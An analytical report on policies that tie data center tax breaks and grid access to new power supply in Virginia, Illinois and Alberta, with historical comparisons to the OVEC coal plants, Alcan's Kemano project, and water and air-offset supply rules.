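Qualifying data center companies in Virginia pay no sales tax on servers, software, chillers or backup generators. To qualify, a company generally has to invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs that pay one and a half times the prevailing local wage. The exemption lasts until 2035, and companies that invest and hire more can keep it until 2040 or 2050, according to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026).

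The cost to the state doubled in two years. It was $928.6 million in fiscal year 2023, and the Virginia Department of Taxation's *2026 Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) puts it at $1.3 billion for 2024 and $1.9 billion for 2025. The legislature's auditors estimated that each dollar of lost tax brought back about 48 cents in other state revenue.

HB 897, a bill from Delegate Rip Sullivan, a Democrat, would have added energy conditions to the exemption. The House of Delegates passed it 61 to 34 on February 17, according to VPAP's *HB897* (2026). To keep the tax break, a data center operator would have had to do four things:

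- From July 2027, stop using any on-site power plant that emits carbon dioxide, except for backup.
- From July 2029, contract for clean energy and capacity, in the percentage that the local utility must reach ten years later. If the utility had to be 60 percent clean in 2040, the data center would have to be 60 percent clean in 2030.
- Switch to backup power that emits no carbon dioxide, by 2035 at the latest.
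- For data centers opening from 2030, meet outside standards for environmental management and efficiency.

The bill's test for new supply was loose. Any plant in PJM qualified if it had not operated before July 2020. In 2029, a data center could therefore have met the condition with a solar farm that opened in 2021, without adding anything to the region's supply. Ireland and Pennsylvania have stricter tests.

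The bill also discouraged developers from building gas plants next to data centers, because they would have lost the exemption even if the plant covered the site's full demand.

Environmental groups argued that the bill would reduce the need for new gas plants. Inside Climate News' *Virginia House Passes Data Center Tax Exemption, With Conditions* quotes Peter Anderson of Appalachian Voices as saying that if data centers matched their new load with clean energy, there would be "absolutely no need for Chesterfield", where the utility Dominion Energy plans a gas plant. That depends on the kind of clean energy, because solar farms contribute little during power shortages. Replacing a gas plant would take a lot of batteries or wind.

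The industry objected that the bill would change the terms of the state's existing agreements with data centers. It also warned that renewable projects are hard to build in Virginia. The same article cites a claim that the tax break influenced 90% of Virginia's data center investment. If so, the threat of losing it would influence companies' decisions, though some might still build without it.

### The budget fight

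HB 897 died in the Senate on March 14, according to BillTrack50's *HB897* (2026), but the House had put a version of the bill's conditions into the state budget. DLA Piper (2026) reported that the House budget would keep the exemption for data centers that removed on-site fossil fuel plants, met clean energy targets ten years ahead of Dominion and installed cleaner backup generators. The Senate wanted to end the exemption outright.

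The dispute lasted months and brought Virginia close to its first government shutdown. Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) reported that lawmakers passed a compromise on June 22. It kept the exemption and added no new energy conditions. In return, data center operators pay a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028, and the state can collect at most $600 million a year.

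A data center that draws a steady 500 MW would owe about $48 million a year (4.38 billion kWh × $0.011). Wingfield notes that operators also owe the tax on electricity they generate themselves, so bringing their own power plant doesn't reduce the tax. A legislative committee is studying the exemption and must make recommendations by December 15, 2026.

### Gas turbines outside Virginia's clean energy law

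The Virginia Clean Economy Act requires utilities to retire their carbon-emitting plants by 2050. It does not cover gas turbines that a data center owns and uses only for itself, according to States Newsroom's *Data centers want to build their own gas turbines* (2026). These turbines also don't need a finding from the state utility commission that they are in the public interest.

Operators of turbines above 25 MW must take part in a regional carbon allowance auction, but Lee Francis of the League of Conservation Voters pointed out that a developer can avoid this by installing several smaller turbines. If he is right, a site with five 20 MW turbines could generate 100 MW from gas without buying allowances.

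Developers want gas turbines mainly because connecting to the grid takes so long. Dominion's data center customers wait an average of seven years for a connection. The utility connects about ten large customers a year and has an estimated 70,000 MW of projects in its queue. Developers who bring their own gas plants can therefore avoid years of waiting, even though no law rewards them for doing so.

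HB 897 would have made developers choose between turbines and the tax exemption. Sullivan said he had not designed it to ban turbines. Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat who wanted to keep the exemption, welcomed data centers that bring their own power. But she worried that Virginia could appear to be on track for its clean energy goals only because the goals didn't cover so much of the generation.

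The gap was still small in July 2026, when Virginia's environmental department had approved one air permit for a data center campus with on-site gas generation and received one other application. Local governments can also block such projects. Prince William County's supervisors rejected a large complex with gas turbines, and developers in Fauquier County switched their plans to fuel cells, which use natural gas without burning it.

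### Illinois: reliable power in proportion to new clean supply

Illinois's POWER Act (SB 4016), introduced in February 2026, would have applied to data centers above 50 MW. It offered two rewards for bringing new clean power supply, according to *Support the POWER Act* (2026), a factsheet from the Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition, the environmental group behind the bill.

The first reward was firm service, power that the utility does not interrupt. A data center would get firm service only in proportion to the new clean supply it brought. If a 500 MW data center brought 300 MW of qualifying supply, the utility could limit it to 300 MW during peak demand. Renewable plants and batteries would qualify if they were new and could deliver power locally. Energy efficiency and commitments to cut demand could also count.

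The second reward was a faster grid connection. To connect ahead of its competitors, a data center would have to secure at least 80 percent clean energy and capacity by 2030, 90 percent by 2035 and 100 percent by 2045. It would also need clean backup power for a growing share of its needs, starting at 25 percent.

E&E News' *Illinois coalition proposes ambitious data center regulations* said the bill would require data centers to supply their own clean energy, while Lydersen, in *Illinois to data centers*, wrote of "perks" for those that did. Lydersen's description is more accurate for most of the state, where a data center that brought no power supply of its own could still connect if it accepted interruptions. But municipal utilities and electric cooperatives would have had to ensure, before signing a contract with a large data center, that new clean supply was built at the data center's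 expense.

The first reward resembles PJM's rejected curtailment plan, except that PJM would have accepted new gas plants. A state law on retail service would avoid FERC's objection that the plan intruded on state authority.

Business groups opposed the bill. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition said the 638-page bill would make it nearly impossible to develop a data center in Illinois, Vandalia Radio reported. The Illinois Manufacturers' Association also criticized it, according to the Daily Herald.

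Illinois legislators ended their session without passing the POWER Act. Governor JB Pritzker had wanted to stop making new tax agreements with data centers from July 2026, but legislators kept the incentives "against the Governor's vision", according to NRDC's *Lawmakers Fail to Pass POWER Act While Continuing Big Tech Tax Incentives*. Data centers that brought clean power would have lost the tax break too, so the pause would not have rewarded new supply. NRDC and its partners plan to bring the bill back in the next session.

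### Alberta: priority for data centers with a matching plant

In June 2025, the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), which runs the province's grid, limited new data center connections to 1,200 MW for projects opening in 2027 and 2028, about 10 percent of the province's peak demand. Two projects received all of it, 970 MW and 230 MW, according to AESO's *Large Load Projects*. Every other developer had to wait for a second phase. *Data Centre West 2026*, from the law firm Bennett Jones, reports that data centers had requested more than 20,600 MW by September 2026, above Alberta's peak demand of about 13,000 MW (Lees and Kennedy, 2026).

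The provincial government set terms for the second phase in its Data Centre Regulation of June 9, 2026. It covers data centers that draw 75 MW or more from the transmission grid. Kennedy, Ignasiak and colleagues (2026), in *Alberta's BYOG Framework*, explain how a developer gets priority through "tethering":

1. The developer links its connection request to a request from one or more power plants. Together, the plants must reliably supply at least the data center's maximum demand. They can be anywhere on Alberta's grid.
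2. AESO processes this pair ahead of large data centers that have no plant.
3. The two projects move through the process together. If the plant is late, shrinks or fails, AESO can delay or cancel the data center's connection.
4. The data center normally cannot draw power until its plant has its own grid service, and it can never draw more than the plant's capacity.

A developer can get around the last step with "bridging", which lets a data center use grid power for up to three years while its plant is being built. The plant must first have approval from the Alberta Utilities Commission. AESO has proposed limiting bridged data centers to 1,600 MW in total, and it would cut their power first in a shortage. Blakes, another law firm, says bridging is open to data centers that have not yet paired with a plant, which would be a much looser rule.

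Bridging could also affect other customers' bills. MacPherson reported in *Temporary Grid Power for Data Centres Will Raise Electricity Bills* that AESO confirmed it expects bridged demand to raise wholesale power prices but reduce transmission costs.

For tethering, a developer can use a new plant, an expansion of an old one, or an existing plant that AESO declares "underutilized". The spare output of an underused plant may help during a shortage, but other customers could have used it even if the data center were never built.

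The regulation allows any type of generation or storage, but AESO's draft process accepts only gas plants. *Power proposal for data centres limited to natural gas* (Weisberg, 2026) reports that this limit was still in the proposal in October. AESO says it will reconsider the limit each time it invites applications. Alberta would therefore accept new gas plants, which would not qualify under the Illinois bill, but not yet new batteries, which would. *Bring Your Own Generation* (2026), a submission from the Pembina Institute, a Canadian clean energy research group, supports the general approach.

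The reward is mostly faster grid access. In a severe shortage, all large data centers, including those whose own plants are running, must still cut their demand before other customers do. Ireland, by contrast, exempts data centers that comply with its rules from mandatory curtailment.

Alberta does not require large data centers to have their own power plants, whereas neighboring Saskatchewan made it mandatory in August for new data centers to supply their own power, according to Friesen (2026) in *Saskatchewan tells new data centres to bring their own power*. The difference may be small in practice, because connection requests in Alberta far exceed what the grid can carry and a developer at the back of the queue has little chance of being connected.

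On December 2, AESO announced that it would extend the policy to data centers on local distribution grids. Calgary Dispatch's *AESO plans new power rules for data centres on Alberta's local grids* (2026) reported that these data centers would have to pair with new generation equal to their demand. AESO intends to submit the rules to the Alberta Utilities Commission in January 2027. It has not decided how to treat projects already in development.

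### Alberta's projects so far

The largest resulting project is a C$13 billion data center that Meta announced in July 2026 for Sturgeon County, near Edmonton. It is paired with the Greenlight Electricity Centre, a 932 MW gas plant that will cost C$4.6 billion.

The new regulation probably did not cause this pairing. AESO lists the project that received 970 MW in the first phase as "GLDC", which appears to mean the Greenlight data center. If so, the developers secured their connection before tethering existed. The plant would also fall 38 MW short of matching the full 970 MW under the new rule.

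No data center appears to have connected through tethering yet. AESO postponed its first invitation for applications from August until later in the fall. Developers also need permission for their power plants. In August, the Alberta Utilities Commission rejected a gas plant for a data center complex in the town of Olds, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alberta Utilities Commission rejects power plant for Olds, Alta., data centre plan* (2026). The developer had planned 1,400 MW of generation there.

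### What a tax exemption is worth against a plant

In the 2025 fiscal year, Virginia gave up $1.9 billion in tax on $33.2 billion of exempt data center purchases, an effective rate of about 5.7 percent. At that rate, the exemption would save a company about $570 million on $10 billion of equipment.

Greenlight is a recent example of what a gas plant costs, at about C$4.9 million per megawatt, or US$3.6 million if a Canadian dollar is worth 72 US cents. The table applies that price to data centers of three sizes, using PJM's 75 percent rating for combined-cycle gas plants.

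| Data center demand | Gas plant needed | Cost of the plant | Share covered by a $570 million exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | 160 MW | $570 million | 100% |
| 250 MW | 333 MW | $1.2 billion | 48% |
| 500 MW | 667 MW | $2.4 billion | 24% |

At 500 MW, the tax exemption is too small to pay for building a plant, but it can still be enough to make a company sign a contract for new supply. The plant also earns money from selling power, and the data center would have to pay for capacity in any case, so it is better to compare the exemption with how much more a new plant costs than ordinary supply. At the $555 ceiling in PJM's emergency purchase, new capacity costs $230 per MW-day more than the July auction price. For 500 MW, that is about $42 million a year, or $630 million over 15 years. The exemption would cover 90 percent of that, and the company would save more tax whenever it replaced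 its servers.

These figures are for gas, which HB 897 would not have accepted. Clean supply could cost more or less.

Faster access to the grid can be worth more than the exemption. If a data center earns $1 million a day, opening 19 months sooner brings in as much revenue as the exemption saves. Avoiding Dominion's average wait of seven years would bring in about $2.6 billion. Profit would be smaller than revenue, but the gap suggests that some Virginia developers would have given up the exemption to run gas turbines.

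Alberta has a tax reward too, but it is weaker. From December 31, 2026, large data centers on the grid will pay a 2 percent levy on computer hardware, according to BLG's *Data Centre Regulation In Alberta* (2026). The rate falls to 1 percent for those that generate their own power and to zero for those off the grid. A company with $10 billion of equipment on the grid would therefore save $100 million by generating its own power. But companies can subtract the levy from their provincial income tax, so a profitable company eventually saves little or nothing by avoiding it.

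### Texas and California

Neither Texas nor California appears to require data centers to bring new generation, though people sometimes describe the two states' data center laws as own-power mandates. Texas's 2025 law, SB 6, lets the state's main grid operator cut power to large customers in an emergency (NCEL, *Data Centers*, a summary for state legislators). In September 2026, Texas regulators adopted connection standards for large customers after dropping a non-refundable fee and extending some deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Governor Greg Abbott had ordered a pause on new data center connections the month before, while the state audited 474,000 MW of requests. That pause may push developers toward on-site plants, but it does not require them to build any. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed seven data center laws on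 September 21, 2026. Three shift the cost of electric infrastructure from households to data centers, three require companies to disclose their use of water and other resources, and one makes data centers ineligible for exemptions from environmental review (Ortiz, 2026, *Newsom clamps down on California data centers*).

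## Power plants built for one industrial customer: uranium enrichment and aluminum

Two power projects from the 1950s, each built for one industrial customer, show who pays when the customer no longer needs the power and who profits when someone else wants it. In Ohio and Indiana, a group of utilities built two coal plants for a federal uranium enrichment plant. In British Columbia, the aluminum company Alcan built a hydroelectric plant for its own smelter, using water rights that the province granted.

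### Two coal plants for a uranium plant

In 1952, the US Atomic Energy Commission was planning a plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. TIME reported that the plant would need more electricity than New York City used. The region had far less than that to spare, so the commission asked 15 private utilities to supply the plant together. Those utilities and their parent companies formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) on October 1, 1952, which signed a 25-year contract with the commission two weeks later.

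The contract, published with later amendments as Law Insider's *Exhibit 10.6* (1952), called for eleven 200 MW generating units. Five went to Kyger Creek in Ohio and six to Clifty Creek in Indiana. Together they could produce 2,200 MW for a customer that expected to need 1,800 MW, so two units could be out of service at once. According to the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation, the two plants were the largest that private industry had ever built.

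Construction was fast. Clifty Creek's first unit started in February 1955, about 28 months after OVEC signed the contract, and its sixth started in March 1956, ahead of a June target. The units came online as the enrichment plant's demand grew from an expected 382 MW in January 1955 to 1,800 MW in November 1956. In the meantime, the utilities agreed to supply up to 465 MW from their existing plants, an arrangement similar to Alberta's bridging for data centers. They also agreed to supply power during later breakdowns.

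Ten utility companies put up $20 million of equity. OVEC planned to borrow the rest by selling $360 million of bonds at 3.75 percent interest and $60 million of notes at 4 percent, according to TIME. Debt would make up about 95 percent of the $440 million total. Lenders presumably accepted so little equity because the customer was the federal government. The U.S. Code's *Electric utility contracts* authorized the commission to sign power contracts of up to 25 years for its enrichment plants and to pay the cost of canceling them.

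### What the government owed if it left

The government paid a demand charge, which covered the plants' fixed costs, and an energy charge for the electricity it used. It could cancel the contract if it no longer needed the power, but it had to keep paying during a notice period. It then owed a cancellation charge worth up to 28 months of slightly reduced demand charges. This cancellation charge shrank with each year of full operation and fell to zero in the eleventh, around 1966.

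The table estimates how much of OVEC's original debt that charge would have covered, assuming OVEC repaid $420 million in equal installments over 25 years, or about $2.2 million a month.

| Year of full operation in which the government gives notice | Cancellation charge | Debt payments covered | Debt outstanding at the start of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28 months | $61 million | $420 million |
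| Sixth | 18 months | $39 million | $364 million |
| Tenth | 5 months | $11 million | $311 million |
| Eleventh | None | $0 | $297 million |

At its highest, the charge would have paid only about 15 percent of the debt. It gave the utilities time to find other buyers, but they bore the rest of the risk. They probably accepted this because they expected to be able to use the power themselves. The contract already let them buy whatever the enrichment plant did not need.

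The government's liability for cancellation was even smaller at first, because the contract capped it at $40 million until Congress authorized more. The government lifted the cap in July 1953.

The contract also let the government send unused power to another enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, but OVEC could keep the power if it released the government from paying for it. This gave OVEC a reason to keep the power whenever it was worth more than it cost. If the government gave notice and stopped using the power early, OVEC had to try to sell it and reduce the government's bill.

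When the Atomic Energy Commission later negotiated for extra power from the plants, an official said that a term of more than five years would be undesirable because nobody knew what the power would cost or whether the plants would produce it, according to the commission's minutes. The enrichment plant's needs did change, and for the year ending in September 1982 an amendment set the government's contract demand at 785 MW, less than half the original figure.

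### After enrichment ended

The government used the power plants for about 46 years. By the end, a newly privatized company was running the Portsmouth enrichment plant to make fuel for commercial reactors, and it chose to close that plant and keep the one at Paducah open. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the power contract, gave notice in September 2000, and the contract ended on April 30, 2003.

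*Testimony on Substitute House Bill 6* (Haugh, 2019) includes an attached history of the government's exit, written by a lawyer for industrial customers. Both men opposed subsidies for the plants, but the history relies largely on OVEC's filings. In 2000, market prices were well above the cost of running the plants, so the government and the utilities could both profit from selling the power elsewhere. The next year, the utilities took over $76.6 million of the government's debt and interest in return for getting more of the power sooner. The government made a final net payment of $97.5 million in 2004, mostly to settle retirement benefits and part of the future cost of closing the plants.

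Rather than let their own agreement expire in the mid-2000s, the utilities extended it in 2004 to 2026, and later to 2040. Ownership still looked valuable in 2004, when Allegheny Energy sold a 9 percent stake for $102 million in cash and the buyer took on $37 million of debt. That price valued the whole business, including its debt, at about $1.5 billion. When one owner asked Kentucky regulators to approve the second extension, it called the plants' power "low-cost" (Louisville Gas and Electric's *Verified Application* (2011)).

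*Two 1950s coal plants defy financial gravity along the Ohio River* (Tomich, 2025) reports that the second extension helped OVEC finance more than $1 billion of pollution controls. Then market prices fell. By the end of 2016, OVEC owed about $1.5 billion, and its owners had promised to cover its costs for another 24 years but had no customer like the government to pay them.

### How Ohio's ratepayers came to pay

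Ohio had opened its electricity market to competition and generally barred utilities from subsidizing related power plants. But in 2013, utilities began asking for help with their OVEC costs, according to Cleveland Scene's *Ohio Finally Ends Subsidies for Two Scandal-Linked Coal Plants*. The state utility commission agreed, and some utilities began collecting a charge for those costs in 2017. House Bill 6, passed in 2019, guaranteed the payments through 2030 and also bailed out nuclear plants. The speaker of the Ohio House later went to federal prison over a $60 million bribery scheme behind the law, WVXU (2025) reported.

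Three utilities sold their shares of the plants' output in the PJM market. Customers paid the difference if the sales brought in less than the power had cost, and received a credit if they brought in more.

American Electric Power (AEP), the largest owner, had predicted that its Ohio customers would gain $110 million over eight years. According to an Ohio Manufacturers' Association analysis that Tomich cites, customers gained in only one year of eight. The association's *Final Wrap-Up on OVEC Power Plant Subsidies* (2025) puts the total subsidy at more than $683 million. The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, estimated about $510 million since January 2020 alone (*Governor DeWine Signs House Bill 15*). Both organizations campaigned against the subsidy.

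Ohio ended the payments on August 14, 2025, just as PJM's capacity prices were rising. Accredited capacity of 1,000 MW earned $10.6 million a year at the 2024/25 price and will earn about $119 million a year at the 2028/29 price. If the plants become profitable, the owners will keep the money and the customers who covered the earlier losses will get no credit.

That may not happen. In December 2024, the ratings company Fitch expected the plants' costs to stay above market prices for the foreseeable future. Fitch made that forecast before the later auctions, but the manufacturers' consultant still estimated in August 2025 that ending the subsidy would save Ohioans more than $400 million through 2030.

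Michigan's commission has refused three times to let Indiana Michigan Power, an AEP subsidiary, recover some of its above-market OVEC costs from customers. The company then asked Indiana to take the OVEC power, arguing that new data centers would need it, and Indiana's regulator approved the request.

The plants are also hard to close because all the owners must agree, and a single owner cannot easily leave. When a FirstEnergy company went bankrupt, it tried to drop its share, but the other owners objected because they would have had to take it over.

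The losses behind Ohio's subsidies came from the owners' decisions to extend their agreement and borrow more, not from the 1952 contract. The government stayed long past the original 25 years, and the plants were still valuable when it left. Some utilities described themselves as stuck with OVEC, but Allegheny's sale in 2004 suggests that they could have sold while prices were high. The owners kept the profits in the good years, and state policy moved much of the later loss to customers who had never agreed to the deal.

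### Kemano: hydropower for an aluminum smelter

Alcan's plant in British Columbia began with a 1950 agreement that gave the company rights to a large amount of water. Alcan used half of it to build the 93-meter Kenney Dam and, eventually, 896 MW of generating capacity at Kemano, according to NS Energy. The smelter at Kitimat opened in 1954, less than four years after the agreement.

The reservoir covered 92,000 hectares and flooded land belonging to the Cheslatta Carrier Nation, which was not part of the deal. The federal government paid the Nation for the land, but the Nation later went to court to challenge Alcan's licenses.

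Alcan owned both the plant and the smelter, so the project needed no power contract between them and no cancellation charge. The dispute was about whether Alcan had to use the power to make aluminum. The company had sold some of the power since the 1950s. It later planned a $1.3 billion expansion of Kemano, backed by a 20-year agreement to sell power to BC Hydro, the provincial utility, but the province canceled the expansion in 1995.

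Kitimat's mayor, Richard Wozney, said that by the early 2000s Alcan could earn more by selling electricity than by smelting aluminum with it. In The Electricity Forum's *Kitimat takes Alcan to court*, he accused the company of cutting aluminum production in the town to sell more power while expanding in Quebec. Kitimat argued that the province had granted Alcan the water in return for local industry and jobs. "This was an exchange, and the Liberals are making it a gift," the city manager told The Tyee (2005), referring to the governing party. The other main party had also encouraged power sales in the 1990s.

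The town lost its case in March 2007, when the province's Supreme Court found no language in the Industrial Development Act or the 1950 agreement that restricted Alcan's power sales, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Energy News (May 01, 2007)* (2007).

The sales may also have helped the smelter. Alcan told Water Power Magazine that a new contract with BC Hydro was vital to a modernization that would raise Kitimat's production capacity by 40 percent. The provincial regulator rejected an earlier version of the contract in December 2006 and approved the new one in January 2008, although the town still objected (The Electricity Forum's *BC Hydro-Alcan power sale deal approved*).

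The Carrier Sekani Tribal Council also challenged the new contract, arguing that the government should have consulted it. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected that claim but did not rule out the council seeking compensation for the original project, according to The Electricity Forum's *Court okays BC Hydro/Rio Tinto Alcan deal*.

### How far the comparison with data centers goes

Like the Portsmouth plant, a large data center can need hundreds of megawatts quickly in a region that does not have them, and the power plant built for it may last for decades after the customer has left. The length of the contract, the exit payment and the right to resell the power then determine who gains or loses.

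The $2.4 billion gas plant from the Virginia comparison would serve a 500 MW data center. If its owner recovered that cost evenly over 25 years, the payments would be $8 million a month before interest. Under OVEC's formula, a data center that gave notice in its tenth year would owe five months of payments, or $40 million, beyond what it paid during the notice period. At the start of that year, about $1.5 billion of the plant's cost would still be unpaid. Some of today's data center tariffs include exit fees meant to narrow this kind of gap.

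A plant owner who can resell the power may not need a large exit fee from the customer. OVEC's owners were glad to have the government's share of the power in 2000, but fifteen years later they wanted somebody else to take the losses. Resale looks safe during PJM's present shortage, though capacity there was cheap as recently as 2024/25.

The federal government was also an unusually good customer. Congress could authorize it to pay cancellation costs, and OVEC could borrow almost all the money it needed at about 4 percent. The government promised to help OVEC get priority for whatever it needed to build quickly. A data center developer, by contrast, may be a new company with few assets and no confirmed tenant, and few developers waiting for gas turbines can expect similar help.

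Kemano is a closer match for a company that owns its own plant, but it runs on falling water, which costs nothing, so Alcan could operate it cheaply for as long as it kept the water rights. The owner of a gas plant has to buy fuel and can lose money on every megawatt-hour if the fuel costs more than the power sells for. Kemano's remote location also limited who could use its electricity at first, while a plant in the PJM region can sell into a large market from the day it opens.

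Computing equipment wears out or becomes obsolete much faster than an enrichment plant or a smelter. A data center company may replace its servers every few years and can reconsider the site each time, so it may leave much sooner than the government left Portsmouth. But a data center is easier to reuse, because another company can install its own servers in the building and take over the power supply. Other companies had little use for the uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio.

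## Rules that demand proof of supply before construction

The power plants at Portsmouth and Kemano came from agreements their customers sought. Governments have also required developers to prove that a scarce resource will be available before they build. California and Arizona do this for water, Florida long did it for roads, and federal law has a similar rule for air pollution. These rules resemble a requirement that data centers bring new power supply, and several are old enough for researchers to have measured their effects.

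### California: a 20-year water supply

California passed two "show me the water" laws in 2001. SB 610 requires the local water utility to write a water supply assessment while a city or county reviews a project's environmental effects. It covers housing developments of more than 500 homes and large commercial and industrial projects. These include industrial plants on more than 40 acres, according to *SB 1085* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Water, Parks, and Wildlife. A large data center could exceed that threshold. SB 221 requires a second check of the water supply, for housing only, before local officials approve dividing the land into lots.

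The utility must compare its water supply over the next 20 years with the needs of the new project, existing customers and other planned growth. It must do this for both normal and dry years, according to the text of SB 221 on Counsel Stack. A shortage does not automatically stop a project. Under SB 610, the utility must explain how it plans to get more water, what that will cost and how long it will take. The city or county then decides whether the supply is sufficient.

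Local governments have rarely rejected projects for lack of water. *Show Me the Water Plan* (Hanak 2010) reports two surveys of local planners and utilities. The first, in 2004, covered 95 projects, nine of which initially had too little water. Local governments asked the developers of seven to find more water or build less, and rejected the other two. The second survey covered 261 projects from 2005 to 2009, with about 542,000 homes in total. Only one project stalled for lack of water.

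The laws had more effect on how developers planned to use water. In the second survey, 27 percent of projects had special requirements, such as using recycled water on landscaping. Hanak found little evidence in the first survey that developers kept projects just below 500 homes to avoid the review.

The one project that stalled was in Yucaipa, where the city required developers to buy and store 20 years' worth of water before connecting. No extra water was for sale during a drought, so the requirement acted as a ban. Requiring new power supply could have the same effect if developers cannot get turbines or connect a new plant, as in Dublin.

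Counting rejections can miss projects that developers delayed, shrank or never proposed. Hanak's *Is Water Policy Limiting Residential Growth?*, a separate study of California's housing supply from 1994 to 2003, found that screening projects for water supply significantly slowed housing growth. Most of that period came before the 2001 laws took effect, so the result mainly describes local rules. Fees based on the cost of connecting homes to the water system did not slow growth. Using evidence from Colorado and New Mexico, *Wet Growth* (Hanak and Chen, 2007) likewise concluded that charging for water may work better than limiting access to it.

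For electricity, this evidence favors charging data centers for new capacity over making each one find its own power plant. But a charge works only if someone uses the money to build that capacity in time.

Colorado and New Mexico also had more trouble with evasion. In slides for RNRF (2020), a natural resources foundation, Hanak reported that state restrictions on building outside city limits moved some development into cities. A loophole for household wells also encouraged some developers to build off the water network, which is comparable to building an islanded data center that runs off the power grid.

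### When the promised water exists only on paper

California's assessments depend on plans that utilities write every five years, and the state checks whether these plans are complete, not whether they are sound. Of the 2005 plans the state had finished reviewing, only 53 percent were complete. Hanak also found local utilities relying on a regional wholesaler, which had not promised them specific amounts, to have enough water. Some utilities' projections of how much they would draw from the same wholesaler were incompatible.

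Electricity regulators face a similar problem if two data centers claim the same power plant. They can check a plant's supply more easily than a water agency can check an aquifer's, because a plant has a meter and a rated output. But they still need a shared record of who has claimed what, and providing one is among the purposes of PJM's proposed registry.

California required water assessments only for projects covered by the state's environmental review law. When the legislature exempted some housing and advanced manufacturing projects from that review in 2025, it also removed the water assessment for them. Legislators were probably unaware of this, according to the committee's analysis. A new law restored the assessments on September 30, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 1085*, 2026). A power supply condition tied to an environmental permit could disappear in the same way if a later law exempted data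 centers from the permit.

### Arizona: a 100-year water supply

Arizona's rule is stricter. In designated areas, including greater Phoenix, a developer cannot divide land and sell lots without showing that enough water will be available for 100 years. The developer must either get service from a city or water company that has already proved its supply or obtain a certificate from the Arizona Department of Water Resources (ADWR). The rule applies to subdivided land, so it would seem not to cover a data center on an undivided parcel.

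A developer who relies on groundwater must submit a study showing that wells can supply the project for 100 years without drawing from more than 1,000 feet below the surface. If the developer proves this and meets the other requirements, ADWR must issue the certificate, according to the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Under Advisement Ruling* (2026).

On June 1, 2023, Governor Katie Hobbs announced that ADWR would stop processing applications for new groundwater-based subdivisions around Phoenix, according to *Phoenix AMA Has an Abundance of Groundwater for the Next 100 Years* (Breedlove, Burnside and colleagues, 2023), in which the lawyers disputed the need for a halt. ADWR's computer model had projected a shortfall of nearly five million acre-feet in the area, according to AZBEX's *Judge Finds ADWR Groundwater Policy Actions Illegal*. That averages about 50,000 acre-feet a year over a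 century. Developers could still qualify by buying farmland and using its water credits or by finding another source.

The halt depended on a change in how ADWR applied the 100-year test. Previously, a developer could pass with a study of a single well site. Under the new approach, ADWR treated groundwater as unavailable throughout the Phoenix area if the model predicted a shortage at any one well there, or if the water level at any point was likely to fall below 1,000 feet. A developer could therefore fail despite having a good local supply.

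Home builders sued, and Judge Scott Blaney ruled for them on April 21, 2026. He found that ADWR had in effect written two new rules without the public process that state law requires, and he barred it from using them. The 100-year statute and the department's 2006 rule remain, and ADWR can still propose the area-wide tests through the proper process. Brodie (2026) reports in *Arizona groundwater ruling could be 'death knell' for 100-year water supply rule* that an expert warned the decision could be a "death knell" for the 100-year requirement, but that may overstate its reach.

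On June 8, Blaney ruled against ADWR again, this time over how much water a developer must find. ADWR had required developers to find 33 percent more than their projects needed, according to *Montenegro Claims Victory after Judge Flips AZ Housing Water Rule* (Kirwan, 2026). A subdivision that needed 300 acre-feet a year had to show about 400. Blaney barred ADWR from enforcing that requirement, according to *Arizona Court Rolls Back Another ADWR Rule. Developers Win—For Now* (Howe, 2026).

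Regulators who require new generation must also decide whether to apply the test to each data center or to the whole region. If a region is short of capacity, they can approve each data center that covers its own demand, or approve none until the whole shortage is gone. Under the second approach, a developer gains nothing by bringing a new power plant.

### Air pollution: offsetting more than a plant emits

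Since 1977, federal law has required large new or expanding sources of pollution to offset their emissions if they are in an area that violates national air quality standards. The owner pays an existing polluter in the same area to cut its emissions permanently. In the most polluted areas, the owner must buy up to 1.5 tons of reductions for each new ton, according to *Is Air Pollution Regulation Too Lenient?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2025).

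If a new factory will emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and the required ratio is 1.2 to 1, its owner needs 120 tons of reductions. A nearby refinery that emits 300 tons could install better controls, cut its emissions to 180 tons and sell the 120-ton reduction. Together, the two sites would emit 280 tons, 20 tons less than the refinery did alone.

The cost depends heavily on location. Shapiro and Walker converted the price of permanent offsets into the price of emitting one ton for one year. The last column below converts that one-year price back into a permanent price, using the 8 to 10 percent discount rate they infer from the market.

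| Market | Price per ton for one year | 120 tons for one year | 120 tons permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many low-priced markets | $100 | $12,000 | $120,000–150,000 |
| US average for nitrogen oxides, low estimate | $1,100 | $132,000 | $1.3–1.7 million |
| US average for nitrogen oxides, high estimate | $4,300 | $516,000 | $5.2–6.5 million |
| Nitrogen oxides in Los Angeles | $10,000 | $1.2 million | $12–15 million |

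Offsets are expensive in Los Angeles because the area has violated the standards since the 1970s, and companies that came earlier have used up most of the cheap reductions. In Houston, the price of offsets for volatile organic compounds, another group of pollutants, rose from below $1,000 a ton before 2010 to more than $10,000. Cheap natural gas had made the area attractive for refining, and demand for offsets exceeded supply. Across all the markets Shapiro and Walker studied, prices rose by 5 to 8 percent a year after inflation.

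Requirements for new power supply could follow the same course. The first data centers would contract for the easiest projects, such as plants that already have a grid connection, and later data centers would pay more. But companies can build more power plants if prices stay high, while there is only so much local pollution to cut.

High offset prices give companies a reason to build in cleaner areas, where the requirement does not apply. Shapiro and Walker measured those prices but did not measure how many plants were built elsewhere. Houston's boom suggests that some companies will pay a high price to be near cheap fuel and existing industry. A data center developer might accept an expensive power requirement in Virginia to be near its customers, but has less reason to do so for a data center that could operate almost anywhere.

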